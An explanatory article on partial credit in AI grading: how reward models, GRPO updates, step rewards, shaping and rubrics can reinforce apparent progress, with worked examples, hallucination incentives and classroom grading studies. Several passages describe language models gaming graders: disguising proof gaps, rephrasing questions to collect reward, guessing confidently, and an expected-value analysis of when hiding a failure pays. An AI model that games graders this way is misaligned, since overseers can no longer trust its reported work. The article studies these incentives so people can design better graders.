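# Partial credit for apparent progress: how graders reward it and what it teaches AI models

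## What partial credit is and how a grade becomes a training signal

Partial credit means the points a grader gives to work that doesn't fully complete a task. Examiners give it for a sound method that ends in an arithmetic error. AI developers give it when they test and train language models, the programs that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. The grader may then be a paid annotator, a test script or a second language model. Partial credit can reward real progress, which brings a full solution nearer. It can also reward apparent progress, meaning features that make work look closer to success whether or not it is, such as plausible steps, a confident tone, length, or a list of things done.

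Take a small problem in arithmetic: prove that n⁵ − n is a multiple of 30 for every whole number n.

A complete proof that n⁵ − n is always a multiple of 30 starts by factoring it into (n − 1) · n · (n + 1) · (n² + 1). The first three factors are consecutive numbers, so at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3, which makes the product a multiple of 6. The product is also a multiple of 5. If n leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 on division by 5, one of the three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 5, and if the remainder is 2 or 3, n² + 1 is a multiple of 5. Since n⁵ − n is a multiple of both 6 and 5, it is a multiple of 30.

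An honest attempt gets as far as 6 in the same way and stops. It ends with a statement that it has no argument for 5, only a check of the cases from n = 1 to n = 10.

A polished attempt also shows that the product is a multiple of 6. It then continues, "By the same reasoning, the product is a multiple of 5," and ends with a neat summary and a boxed conclusion. That reasoning fails because when n = 2, the consecutive numbers are 1, 2 and 3, and none of them is a multiple of 5. The factor of 5 in this case comes from n² + 1, which the attempt doesn't address.

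The candid and polished attempts are worth the same as mathematics, since both prove 6 and neither proves 5. The candid one arguably deserves slightly more credit, because its reader knows where to pick up the work. A grader that scores the polished attempt higher is rewarding appearance. A grader that passes it as a complete proof has produced a false positive, meaning it has accepted work as satisfying the task when a better-informed judge would reject it.

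Whether a grader confuses real progress with apparent progress, whether the score reaches a learner, and whether the learner changes because of it are separate questions. If a polished answer fools the graders of a public leaderboard but nobody trains on those scores, the ranking is wrong but no model learns from the error. Even a learner that receives the score may not change, just as a student can get an undeserved mark and study exactly as before. An experiment showing that polish fools annotators therefore doesn't show whether any model learned to polish, which takes a different experiment to find out.

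### From score to update

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. Researchers call the model in training the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing the next output. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by reward, shifting its probabilities toward outputs that scored well. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a service the company is winding down, summarizes the cycle as sample, grade, update.

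Sampling means giving the policy the same problem several times and collecting its answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512.

A script or a judge then gives each answer a number, or a judge picks the better of two answers. A script can grade a maths question with a known answer, but it can't grade advice or an essay, and people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. Developers therefore often collect judgments on a sample of pairs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the grader's score and supplies rewards in the grader's place. The usual objective for training a reward model pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. It constrains only the difference between the two scores, as Liu, Xu and colleagues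 (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, and sets no absolute standard of quality.

A reward model can learn its graders' habits along with their judgment. If graders consistently preferred polished attempts to candid ones, the reward model will learn to give higher scores to whatever distinguishes the polished ones. To limit this in the helpfulness reward model for *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had an earlier model judge each pair of answers four times, with their order randomised. The team also kept the preferred and rejected answers in its 66,000 pairs comparable in length, so that the reward model would be less likely to learn that longer is better.

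Last comes the update. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. It usually also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective as the expected reward minus this penalty.

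Suppose the policy produces two candid attempts and two polished ones at the proof problem, and the grader gives the candid ones 0.4 and the polished ones 0.6. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the formula gives each candid attempt an advantage of −1 and each polished one +1. The update makes unsupported claims of completeness more likely and admissions of a gap less likely, although all four attempts contain the same amount of mathematics.

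If the grader is almost fair, with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, the advantages are still −1 and +1, because dividing by the standard deviation scales any gap to the same size. Some versions of the algorithm, including the one in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), leave out the division, so a small bias stays small.

The effect of a score also depends on the other answers in the group. If a complete proof that scores 1.0 replaces one of the candid attempts, the average rises to 0.65. The polished attempts, still at 0.6, are now slightly below average, so the update makes them less likely. Excess credit for polish therefore does most of its harm on problems that the policy hardly ever solves, which are also the problems where people most want to give partial credit.

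The advantage is also a single number for the whole answer. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. When the polished attempt gets +1, every token in its sound factoring and in its empty sentence about 5 gets +1.

### What the reward can attach to

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. Developers use it where a program can check that result. For maths, the scripts in *DeepSeek-R1* compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming problems a compiler ran the model's code against a set of tests. Appearances can still affect this kind of reward. If the problem is reworded to ask for the largest whole number that divides n⁵ − n for every n, the answer is 30. The polished attempt ends with 30 and gets full marks, while a candid attempt that claims only what was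 proved ends with 6 and gets nothing. OpenAI advises its customers to make tasks "guess-proof" because a model can reach the right answer by a wrong route.

A step reward is a reward for an intermediate step. Researchers use step rewards for multi-step maths and for AI agents (models that take actions such as browsing or running code), where one attempt can involve many separate decisions. In the proof, the factoring, the argument for 2 and the argument for 3 might each earn a reward.

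Often a process reward model judges the work by scoring each step of a solution. Researchers on mathematical reasoning use such models to pick the best of many solutions, steer a search, and supply rewards in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a common design in which each step gets a label of −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral or +1 for correct.

The meaning of the label varies, though. Liu and colleagues distinguish correctness labels, which concern the step itself, from value labels, which estimate the chance that the step leads to a correct final answer. The two can differ for the sentence "by the same reasoning, the product is a multiple of 5". It is a bad step, so its correctness label should be −1. But its value label could be high, because anyone who continues from it will probably finish with the right answer, 30.

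A rubric is a list of weighted criteria against which a grader scores a response. Developers use rubrics to train models on work that has no checkable answer, such as science explanations or long reports. Lambert's book reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Some of its criteria can almost be checked by counting, such as exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. Others ask for "a sense of intrigue" or language that stimulates curiosity. A template for science questions in the book has weights from 1 to 5 and small negative weights for common mistakes.

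A rubric for the proof might give 1 point for showing divisibility by 2, 1 for divisibility by 3, 3 for divisibility by 5, and 1 for clear writing. The complete proof gets all 6 points. The candid attempt gets 3. The polished attempt also gets 3 if the grader notices the gap, but 6 if the grader misses it and gives the points for divisibility by 5.

OpenAI's guide contains a real scoring scheme with the same difficulty. The task is to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy, including whether the company encrypts data in transit, which the policy doesn't mention. An answer that flags the need for a review scores 1.0, while a flat "yes" scores 0.5 as partially correct. Yet the same grading prompt reserves 0.0 for answers that invent policy details, which the flat "yes" seems to do. A separate check on the verdict carries half the total weight and lowers that answer's overall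 score to 0.25. Training may still reinforce the answer, because the update depends on how attempts compare, and 0.25 may be the top score in a group where no attempt flags the gap.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted to measure. OpenAI's companion guide, *Graders*, offers a simple way to detect it, which is to check whether the model scores well with the grader but badly with human experts.

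### Why anyone gives partial credit

Giving full marks for complete work and none for the rest teaches a model almost nothing on hard problems, even though it seems the cautious policy given the above.

Suppose the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training samples 16 attempts. The chance that all 16 fail is 0.999 to the sixteenth power, or 98.4%. All the scores are then zero, the average is zero, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. (Sixteen successes out of 16 would contribute nothing either, but that is a nicer problem to have.)

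| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 | Average number of groups sampled to get one with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 6.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 625 |

If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on every question, about 60% of batches of 512 answers would contain no success. A single success in a group of 16 gets a large advantage, about +3.9 against −0.26 for each failure. This signal is strong but rare, and the groups without a success take just as much computing.

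*Max Out GRPO Signal* calls this the "dead zone", and Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) call it the "zero-reward barrier" in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*. OpenAI tells customers that the model must already have some success at the task, because the method can't raise a success rate of 0%.

According to Lambert, many developers avoid such problems by sampling each training problem beforehand, perhaps 16 times, and keeping only those that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. This discards the hardest problems, which may be the ones the developers most wanted solved. Another option is to make hard problems easier, as *Max Out GRPO Signal* does by giving the model the start of a reference solution to complete.

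Partial credit is a third response. Suppose a problem has three stages and the policy gets through each of them one time in ten, which gives the same overall success rate of 1 in 1,000. If the grader gives a third of a point for each completed stage, 81% of groups contain at least one attempt that passes the first stage and scores above zero, so training has a signal to use. Once the policy nearly always passes the first stage, its overall success rate is 1 in 100. Once it nearly always passes the second, the rate is 1 in 10, which is high enough for training to continue on the outcome reward alone.

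There are different ways to decide what a stage is worth. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes methods that estimate how likely an unfinished attempt is to reach the answer, methods that check each segment of the reasoning for correctness, and its own method, which assigns credit using a reference solution for each task. The advice to practitioners is less specific. OpenAI recommends that they "produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp," because gradual scores help the training algorithm find which changes matter. Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* documentation also suggests giving partial credit rather than only 0 or 1.

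The three-stage calculation assumes a grader that can recognise a completed stage. Suppose the grader also rewards sentences that only claim a stage is complete, and that the policy already writes such a sentence in three attempts out of ten, but the real argument in only one out of ten. Three quarters of the rewarded attempts are then empty, and because they earn the same reward as the real ones, they receive three quarters of the reinforcement. The empty claims are reinforced more simply because they are easier to produce. A better grader would remove this problem, but even with a perfect one, intermediate rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only under certain formal conditions.

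## Theory: when rewarding intermediate progress keeps the goal intact

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and rode the other half without penalty.

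Researchers call extra reward of this kind shaping, and they use it for the same purpose as partial credit.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote the passage about the circles and reduce the problem to a line of four positions with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions loses 1 point and the move into the goal earns 100, so a direct ride from the first position scores −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. If every forward move between positions earns an extra 3 points, it nets +2 while a backward move still loses 1, so going one forward and one back earns 1 point and returns the bicycle to where it was. The direct ride now scores 106, but going back and forth 107 times scores 107 without ever reaching the goal. A rider who plans to finish also scores higher by doing one more loop first.

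Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper behind the slides, found the condition under which a bonus can't do this. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough measure of how close it is to the goal. When the learner moves from s to s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner gains reward when the potential rises and loses reward when it falls.

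Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting (γ = 1), a forward move still adds 3 points to the reward, but a backward move now subtracts 3. If the goal, where the ride ends, has potential 0, the last move subtracts 9.

| | No bonus | Bonus for forward moves only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward and one back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Direct ride to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
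| Ten loops, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 77 |

The first and last columns agree because the terms cancel. Over three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses are:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
\+ γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
\+ γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)
= γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

When the discounted bonuses are added up, every potential between the first and the last cancels. After T moves the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which reduces to −Φ(s₀) if the final situation has potential zero. That amount depends only on where the learner started. The bonus therefore shifts the expected reward of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

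*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, unless the designer knows more about the task, a bonus of any other form may make an inferior policy earn the most reward.

### Credit that the learner pays back

Shaping differs from ordinary partial credit because the potential is zero at the end of an attempt. A student who gets 6 marks out of 10 for an unfinished proof keeps them, but a ride that climbs to potential 9 and stops there loses the 9 points as it ends. The learner loses this credit whether or not the attempt succeeds.

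Suppose that, in the earlier problem with three stages worth a third of a point each, one approach always completes two stages and then hits a dead end, while another solves the whole problem half the time and completes no stages otherwise. If only the outcome is rewarded, the first approach earns 0 and the second averages 0.5. If the learner instead keeps credit for each completed stage, the first earns 0.67 and the second still averages 0.5, so training favours the approach that never solves the problem. This comes entirely from letting the learner keep the credit, since the grader makes no mistakes and the first approach makes real progress.

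*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time milestone bonus stops a learner from collecting the same reward repeatedly but can still change which course of action it prefers. *ELLA* (2021), a method that gives bonuses for completing subtasks, subtracts the accumulated bonus at the last step of a successful run, so the run's return is the same as it would be without bonuses. Its guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same applies to situations from which the task can be solved.

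Credit for progress that is later taken back in full has no effect on GRPO training, at least in the form that gives each answer a single score. All 16 answers to a question start from the same place, so the credit adds the same constant to each score, and the constant disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group average. If all 16 answers fail, their advantages are still zero. To get a signal from such a group, a developer has to reward the steps separately, or let some failures keep more credit than others and give up the guarantee that the goal stays intact.

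Rewarding steps separately can help because the learner gets immediate feedback on a good move. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) studies learners that estimate how much reward each action will lead to. It shows that a learner given a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potential added to its estimates. The bonus therefore helps about as much as using the potential as a first guess, and it can hurt if that guess is bad.

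*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows how much the guess matters. An agent had 324 steps to reach the opposite corner of a small grid, passing through the single opening in a line of wall or lava, and it saw only a small area around itself. One bonus rewarded each move that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize moving away, much like the bicycle's. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task, and nearly all of their test runs contained loops. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever earned about 2.0 in discounted reward, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal. When the same distance was used as a potential, all ten agents learned to get past the wall and seven out of ten learned to get past the lava.

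Agents given a bonus based on straight-line distance to the goal still learned no faster than agents with no bonus. Straight-line distance measures apparent progress, since an agent stuck behind a wall can be near the goal in a straight line but far from it by any route it could take. A potential based on the number of steps along the shortest open path did help. On the lava task, it raised the success rate, averaged over training, from 0.56 without a bonus to 0.84.

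Setting the potential to zero at the end of a run also had a side effect. Potentials ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and falling into the lava, which also ends a run, raised the potential to 0 at once. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole run, the bonuses add up to the same total however the run ends, and dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. In the first 500,000 steps, 53% of runs with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23% without a bonus. With a smaller window, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential never learned to get past the wall, though every agent without a bonus did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation for this, but it failed, and the cause remains unknown.

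### Progress as a change in the chance of success

A grid has a map from which a program can read off the distance to the goal. A half-written proof has nothing of the kind. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measure the distance by experiment instead. They stop a solution after a given step, let a model finish it many times, and count how often the final answer is correct. The progress of a step is the change in that frequency:

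A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

Here, s is the solution so far, a is the next step, and μ is the model that completes the solution. V is μ's chance of reaching the right answer before step a, and Q is its chance after.

Earlier methods mostly scored a step by Q alone, which mixes the merit of the step with that of everything before it. In one of the paper's examples, a search that ranks steps by Q keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and discards one that raised it by 0.20, because the first started from a better position.

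Setlur and colleagues add progress to the ordinary outcome reward. A step in the solution of the model being trained, π, gets

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

where α sets the weight of the progress term. The obvious choice would be to let π finish its own solutions. But the standard training update already works out π's own change in success, so with μ = π the extra term teaches it nothing that the outcome reward didn't. On a hard problem it is also close to zero everywhere, since π fails from almost any starting point. A very strong finisher has the opposite defect. It succeeds from almost any starting point, including one where the last step only restated the question, and so its chance hardly changes from step to step.

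A convenient finisher in between is π itself with K tries, of which a perfect judge picks the best. If π succeeds with probability p, this finisher succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises π's own chance from 0.10 to 0.30:

| Finisher | Chance before the step | Chance after it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| π with one try | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| π with 4 tries | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
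| π with 32 tries | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The experiments matched this arithmetic. When the team used progress scores to guide a search for solutions, a finisher with 4 tries did better than one with 2 or 32. The finisher can be weaker than the model it helps, because its usefulness depends on how well it distinguishes good steps from bad ones. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter model was the best finisher for a 9-billion-parameter model.

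The gains were large for this line of work, in which step rewards from automatic labels had until then added only 1 to 2% over outcome reward models. On a standard set of competition maths problems, search with the progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than picking the best complete solution with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as efficient in computing. Reinforcement learning gained more than 6% in accuracy and needed about a fifth or a sixth as many samples. (Developers also have to choose whether to sum the step scores of a solution or take the lowest, a choice that training experiments have since tested.)

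In one failed variant, the team rewarded steps by the strong finisher's absolute chance of success, Q^μ, instead of the change in it. The resulting models only rephrased the question. Rephrasing earned a high score because the finisher could solve the problem from a rephrased question as well as from anything else. The high estimate of success was accurate, but the score gave the model credit for work that the finisher would have done.

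Over a whole answer, the changes add up to the final result (1 or 0) minus the finisher's chance at the outset, because the intermediate values cancel as the potentials did in the theorem. An answer that climbs to 0.8 and then ends wrong loses that 0.8. However, the training rule credits each step with its own change and doesn't penalize an early step for what goes wrong later. Setlur and colleagues intend this, so that the model learns good first steps from solutions that fail. As a result, the strict guarantee no longer applies, and the method relies on the quality of the progress estimates.

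Those estimates also share the weakness of the test for success, which checks whether the final answer matches the known one. An empty sentence would count as progress if it steered the finisher toward the right answer, as the polished attempt's "by the same reasoning" might.

### When disguising a failure pays

So far the credit has gone to attempts whose position the grader can more or less measure. Suppose instead that the grader may miss a flaw, and that the learner can't finish the task. It can hand in an honest unfinished answer, which earns h. Or it can disguise the gap, as the polished proof does. A disguised answer earns the full 1 point if the grader misses the flaw. If the grader finds it, which happens with probability d, the answer earns c. The disguise pays on average when

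(1 − d) + dc > h

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader finds 60% of flaws (d = 0.6) and gives a flawed answer 0.2 when it finds the flaw (c = 0.2) and 1 when it misses it. A disguised answer then earns 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52 on average. That is 0.22 more than an honest unfinished answer would earn if the grader gave it 0.3, but 0.08 less if the grader gave it 0.6.

The drawback of raising h is that it shrinks the gain from finishing. For a learner that never disguises anything, a complete answer earns 0.7 more than an incomplete one when h is 0.3, but only 0.4 more when h is 0.6. Suppose another try at the missing step works one time in five and lowers the reward by 0.1, perhaps through a penalty on length. When h is 0.3, the try brings in 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 on average, which is more than the 0.1 it loses. When h is 0.6, it brings in only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is less.

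For a learner that does disguise its failures, the gain from finishing falls much less, from 0.48 to 0.40, because its alternative to finishing was already worth 0.52. Raising the credit for honesty doesn't reduce this learner's gain from finishing until h exceeds 0.52.

Raising the detection rate d or lowering c, the score for a disguise that the grader finds, can also make honesty score higher on average. This happens once d exceeds (1 − h) ÷ (1 − c). With h = 0.3 and c = 0.2, the grader would have to find more than 87.5% of flaws, while with h = 0.6 it would have to find more than half. A developer could also leave h at 0.3 and lower c, but with 60% detection c has to be below about −0.17, so a score of zero isn't enough.

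The rubric for the n⁵ − n proof does poorly by this standard, since a candid attempt gets no more points than a polished one whose gap the grader notices. Because h and c are equal, hiding a gap loses no points when the grader catches it, and it raises the expected score at any detection rate below 100%. To remove that incentive, the rubric would need to deduct points for claiming a result without proving it.

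None of this requires the model to calculate the odds, because training reinforces whichever kind of answer scores higher. But training can't reinforce disguised answers if the model never produces any, however high they would score.

### Scores for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give no credit (h = 0) for "I don't know", the shortest honest unfinished answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models keep producing confident falsehoods. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining, however small p is.

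Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit because a language model scores responses from 1 to 10. But its rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" response that contains a fabrication. A graded scale helps honesty only if the honest answer scores higher than the flawed one.

They propose an old remedy from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers, and add that the question itself should state the penalty. A test that deducts t/(1 − t) points for an error and gives 0 for abstaining makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t. At confidence t, the expected gain, t, equals the expected loss, (1 − t) × t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points for t = 0.9.

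Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, express the same rule as partial credit, which gives 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. The credit t corresponds to h in the disguise inequality. With c = 0, a disguise has the higher expected reward when 1 − d is greater than h, and a guess does when p is greater than t. A lucky guess and an error that the grader overlooks receive the same reward.

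The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. When the scoring rule was stated in the question, GPT-5-mini scored higher. In a case study of four leading models from late 2025, Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

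Smaller models hardly react to the numbers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9, with that line in place, changed the rate by less than one percentage point, in the wrong direction. One possible excuse is that the models don't know how likely they are to be right. Moon therefore told them the probability outright and asked whether to give the answer, and they still barely took the threshold into account. In these models a high abstention rate shows obedience to the wording and says little about incentives. (How models behave when someone tells them that grading is all-or-nothing or fractional is a separate experimental question.)

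OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the 2025 paper, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. According to the 2026 paper, developers choose their data, architectures and algorithms by evaluation scores, so they tend to end up with models that guess. That is plausible, but the benchmark analysis shows only that the incentive to guess exists, not how much guessing it has produced.

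### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists met the same problem in employment contracts. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. In its example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to neglect what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

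In the version with two tasks, where the employer can't measure the second at all, the best rate of pay for the first is

(B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ N

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the first and second tasks, respectively. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the worker takes away from the second task for each extra unit spent on the first. N is at least 1 and grows with the noise in the measurement, because a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for uncertain pay.

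Suppose measurement is perfect, so N is 1, and each unit of effort on the first task takes half a unit from the second. If the two tasks are equally valuable, the employer should pay 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what the first task is worth. If the second task is three times as valuable, the formula gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The employer would then do better with a fixed wage than with any bonus for the first task, even though that task is useful and the employer can measure it perfectly.

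For a rubric, this means that a criterion's weight should depend on how reliably graders can check the other criteria, as well as on its own value and how reliably they can check it. Clear layout has some value in a proof and graders can recognise it, but the reward for it should go down if they can't reliably check the argument. The analogy is limited because a model in training has no dislike of effort or risk. One kind of work can still crowd out another, though, because an answer has a limited length and an update that makes one continuation more likely has to make others less likely.

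The formula also covers tasks that help each other. C₁₂ is then negative, and the best reward rate for the measurable task goes up. For example, checking n⁵ − n for n = 1 to n = 10 is easy to grade and may reveal the pattern of remainders that the proof needs. Boxing a conclusion is just as easy to grade but doesn't help with the proof.

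## Classroom studies: how teachers mark incomplete and unclear work

The inequality for disguised failures treated the grader's chance of finding a flaw as fixed. In a classroom, students partly control that chance by how much of their reasoning they write down. If a student writes three bare equations instead of explaining every step, the teacher may not see any of the mistakes in the reasoning.

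Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004), in *Grading student problem solutions*, studied how teachers respond to this difference. They interviewed 30 physics teachers at colleges and universities in Minnesota and asked them to mark five student solutions to an exam problem out of 10. In the problem, someone whirls a stone on a string in a vertical circle with a radius of 65 cm and lets go when the stone is moving straight up. The stone rises to 23 metres above the lowest point of the circle. Students must find the force on the string when the stone passes that lowest point. The correct answer is 1,292 newtons.

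Two of the solutions set up the conflict that interested the researchers. The explained solution names the principles it uses and gives reasons for its steps. It also contains two mistakes, which the researchers boxed so that the teachers wouldn't have to look for them. Its author misread the problem and wrongly assumed that the stone moves round the circle at constant speed. The mistakes cancel, so the answer is right. (This can happen quite easily. A student who measures the 23 metres from the point of release, and not from the bottom of the circle, gets too high a speed at release. But the stone really does move that fast at the bottom, so assuming constant speed then gives the correct speed there.)

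The terse solution reaches the same answer in three lines, with no explanation. Its equations all appear nearly unchanged in the explained solution, so the student who wrote it may have made the same two mistakes. But the equations also follow from a correct argument, and nothing on the page shows which reasoning the student used.

Thirteen teachers marked the terse solution higher, 12 marked the explained solution higher, and 5 gave both the same mark. The type of college explained little of this variation, since teachers differed more within each type than between types.

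### Who has to prove what

Henderson and colleagues closely analysed the interviews with six teachers from a research university. Five said that seeing the reasoning helps them tell how a student approached a problem. Yet all six wanted specific evidence of a misunderstanding before they took off points, and five tended to read correct thinking into work that didn't show it.

A teacher who holds all these views will find the terse solution hard to grade. Henderson and colleagues describe how teachers resolve this in terms of who bears the "burden of proof." A teacher who puts the burden on the student gives points only when the student shows correct knowledge and procedures. A teacher who takes on the burden deducts points only when there is explicit evidence of a mistake.

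| Teacher | Explained solution | Terse solution | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 | on the student |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 | on the grader |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9.2 | on the grader |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | on the grader |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | on the grader |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | on the grader |

Teacher 5 gave the terse solution full marks because it had the right answer and "it doesn't say anything wrong". Teacher 1 thought it might be perfect but gave it 4, since nothing showed that the student understood it. Teacher 4 believed that the student understood the physics but still took off points, under a rule that students must show their reasoning. Such a rule can make explanation worthwhile even when the grader carries the burden of proof, but only if the penalty is big enough. Teachers 3 and 6 had the same rule but did not mark the explained solution higher.

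In *Instructors' Ideas about Problem Solving*, an earlier report on the same interviews, Kuo, Heller and colleagues wrote that only one of the five teachers who said they valued reasoning graded accordingly. The usual compromise was to take one to three points off the terse solution and add a comment asking the student to show the reasoning next time. A student who gets 9 out of 10 may pay more attention to the score than to the comment.

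Graduate teaching assistants do much of the marking at large American universities. In *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices*, Marshman, Maries and colleagues (2016) gave the two solutions to 43 assistants at the start of a training course. When marking the solutions as quiz answers, 28 assistants (65%) scored the terse one higher and 10 (23%) the explained one, with average scores of 8.3 and 7.1. When marking them as homework, 25 scored the terse one higher and 15 the explained one, with averages of 7.1 and 6.7, a difference small enough to be chance.

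For the quiz, nine assistants wrote that they could follow the terse solution or that the student obviously understood, and another nine complained that it gave too little evidence of understanding. Six excused the missing reasoning because students are short of time in a quiz, and five liked the brevity. For homework, the number who complained about missing evidence rose to 17. One assistant recognized that the student who wrote the terse solution might have made the same mistakes as the one who explained their reasoning, and took off one point for homework but gave full marks for the quiz.

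These graders gave little weight to visible effort. About half mentioned features such as a diagram or a check of the answer, but fewer than one in five considered them when deciding the mark. Over 80% marked the explained solution on its physics and took off points for the principles it misapplied. The terse solution contained no apparent mistake, so only about 30% said they marked it on its physics. The graders mostly started from full marks and subtracted points for the errors they could see, which rewarded solutions with no visible errors.

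The polished proof that n⁵ − n is a multiple of 30 earns undeserved credit because it includes a sentence that claims more than it proves. The terse solution earns it by leaving sentences out, so a grader who has learned to distrust padding could still be too generous to its three bare equations.

However, full marks for the terse solution may be correct. Its equations fit the correct argument as well as the faulty one, and none of the researchers could ask its author which was intended. The studies show how graders mark work when they can't tell whether the reasoning is right, but not how often the generous graders are wrong.

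### Whether it pays to explain

If graders must find an error before deducting points, a student with the right answer gains nothing by adding a sound explanation and loses points by adding a flawed one. On average, the 43 assistants gave the answer with a flawed explanation 1.2 points less than the answer with no explanation.

But students taking an exam don't know that their answer is right. If it is wrong, three bare equations give a grader little to reward. Suppose, to invent two figures, that a wrong answer earns 5 points with an explanation and nothing without one. If q is the chance that the answer is right, a student whose reasoning has flaws like those in the explained solution does better by explaining when

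7.1q + 5(1 − q) > 8.3q

This holds when q is below about 81%. Explanation then works like insurance, which the most confident students have a reason to drop.

Henderson and colleagues expect students to work this out by comparing marked papers, and to conclude that explaining can lose them marks. The prediction is reasonable, but neither Henderson's group nor Marshman's followed students to see whether they began to write less.

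### What a rubric changed

An obvious remedy is to give points for explanation directly. Marshman, Sayer and colleagues (2018) tried this with 15 new assistants in *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices*. Before the assistants saw a rubric, seven scored the explained solution higher, six scored the terse one higher, and two gave both the same score. The explained solution averaged 7.9 and the terse one 7.1, so the preference for terseness among the 43 earlier assistants doesn't hold for every group. When the quiz marks from both groups of assistants and the 30 teachers are combined, 47 of 88 graders scored the terse solution higher and 29 scored the explained one higher.

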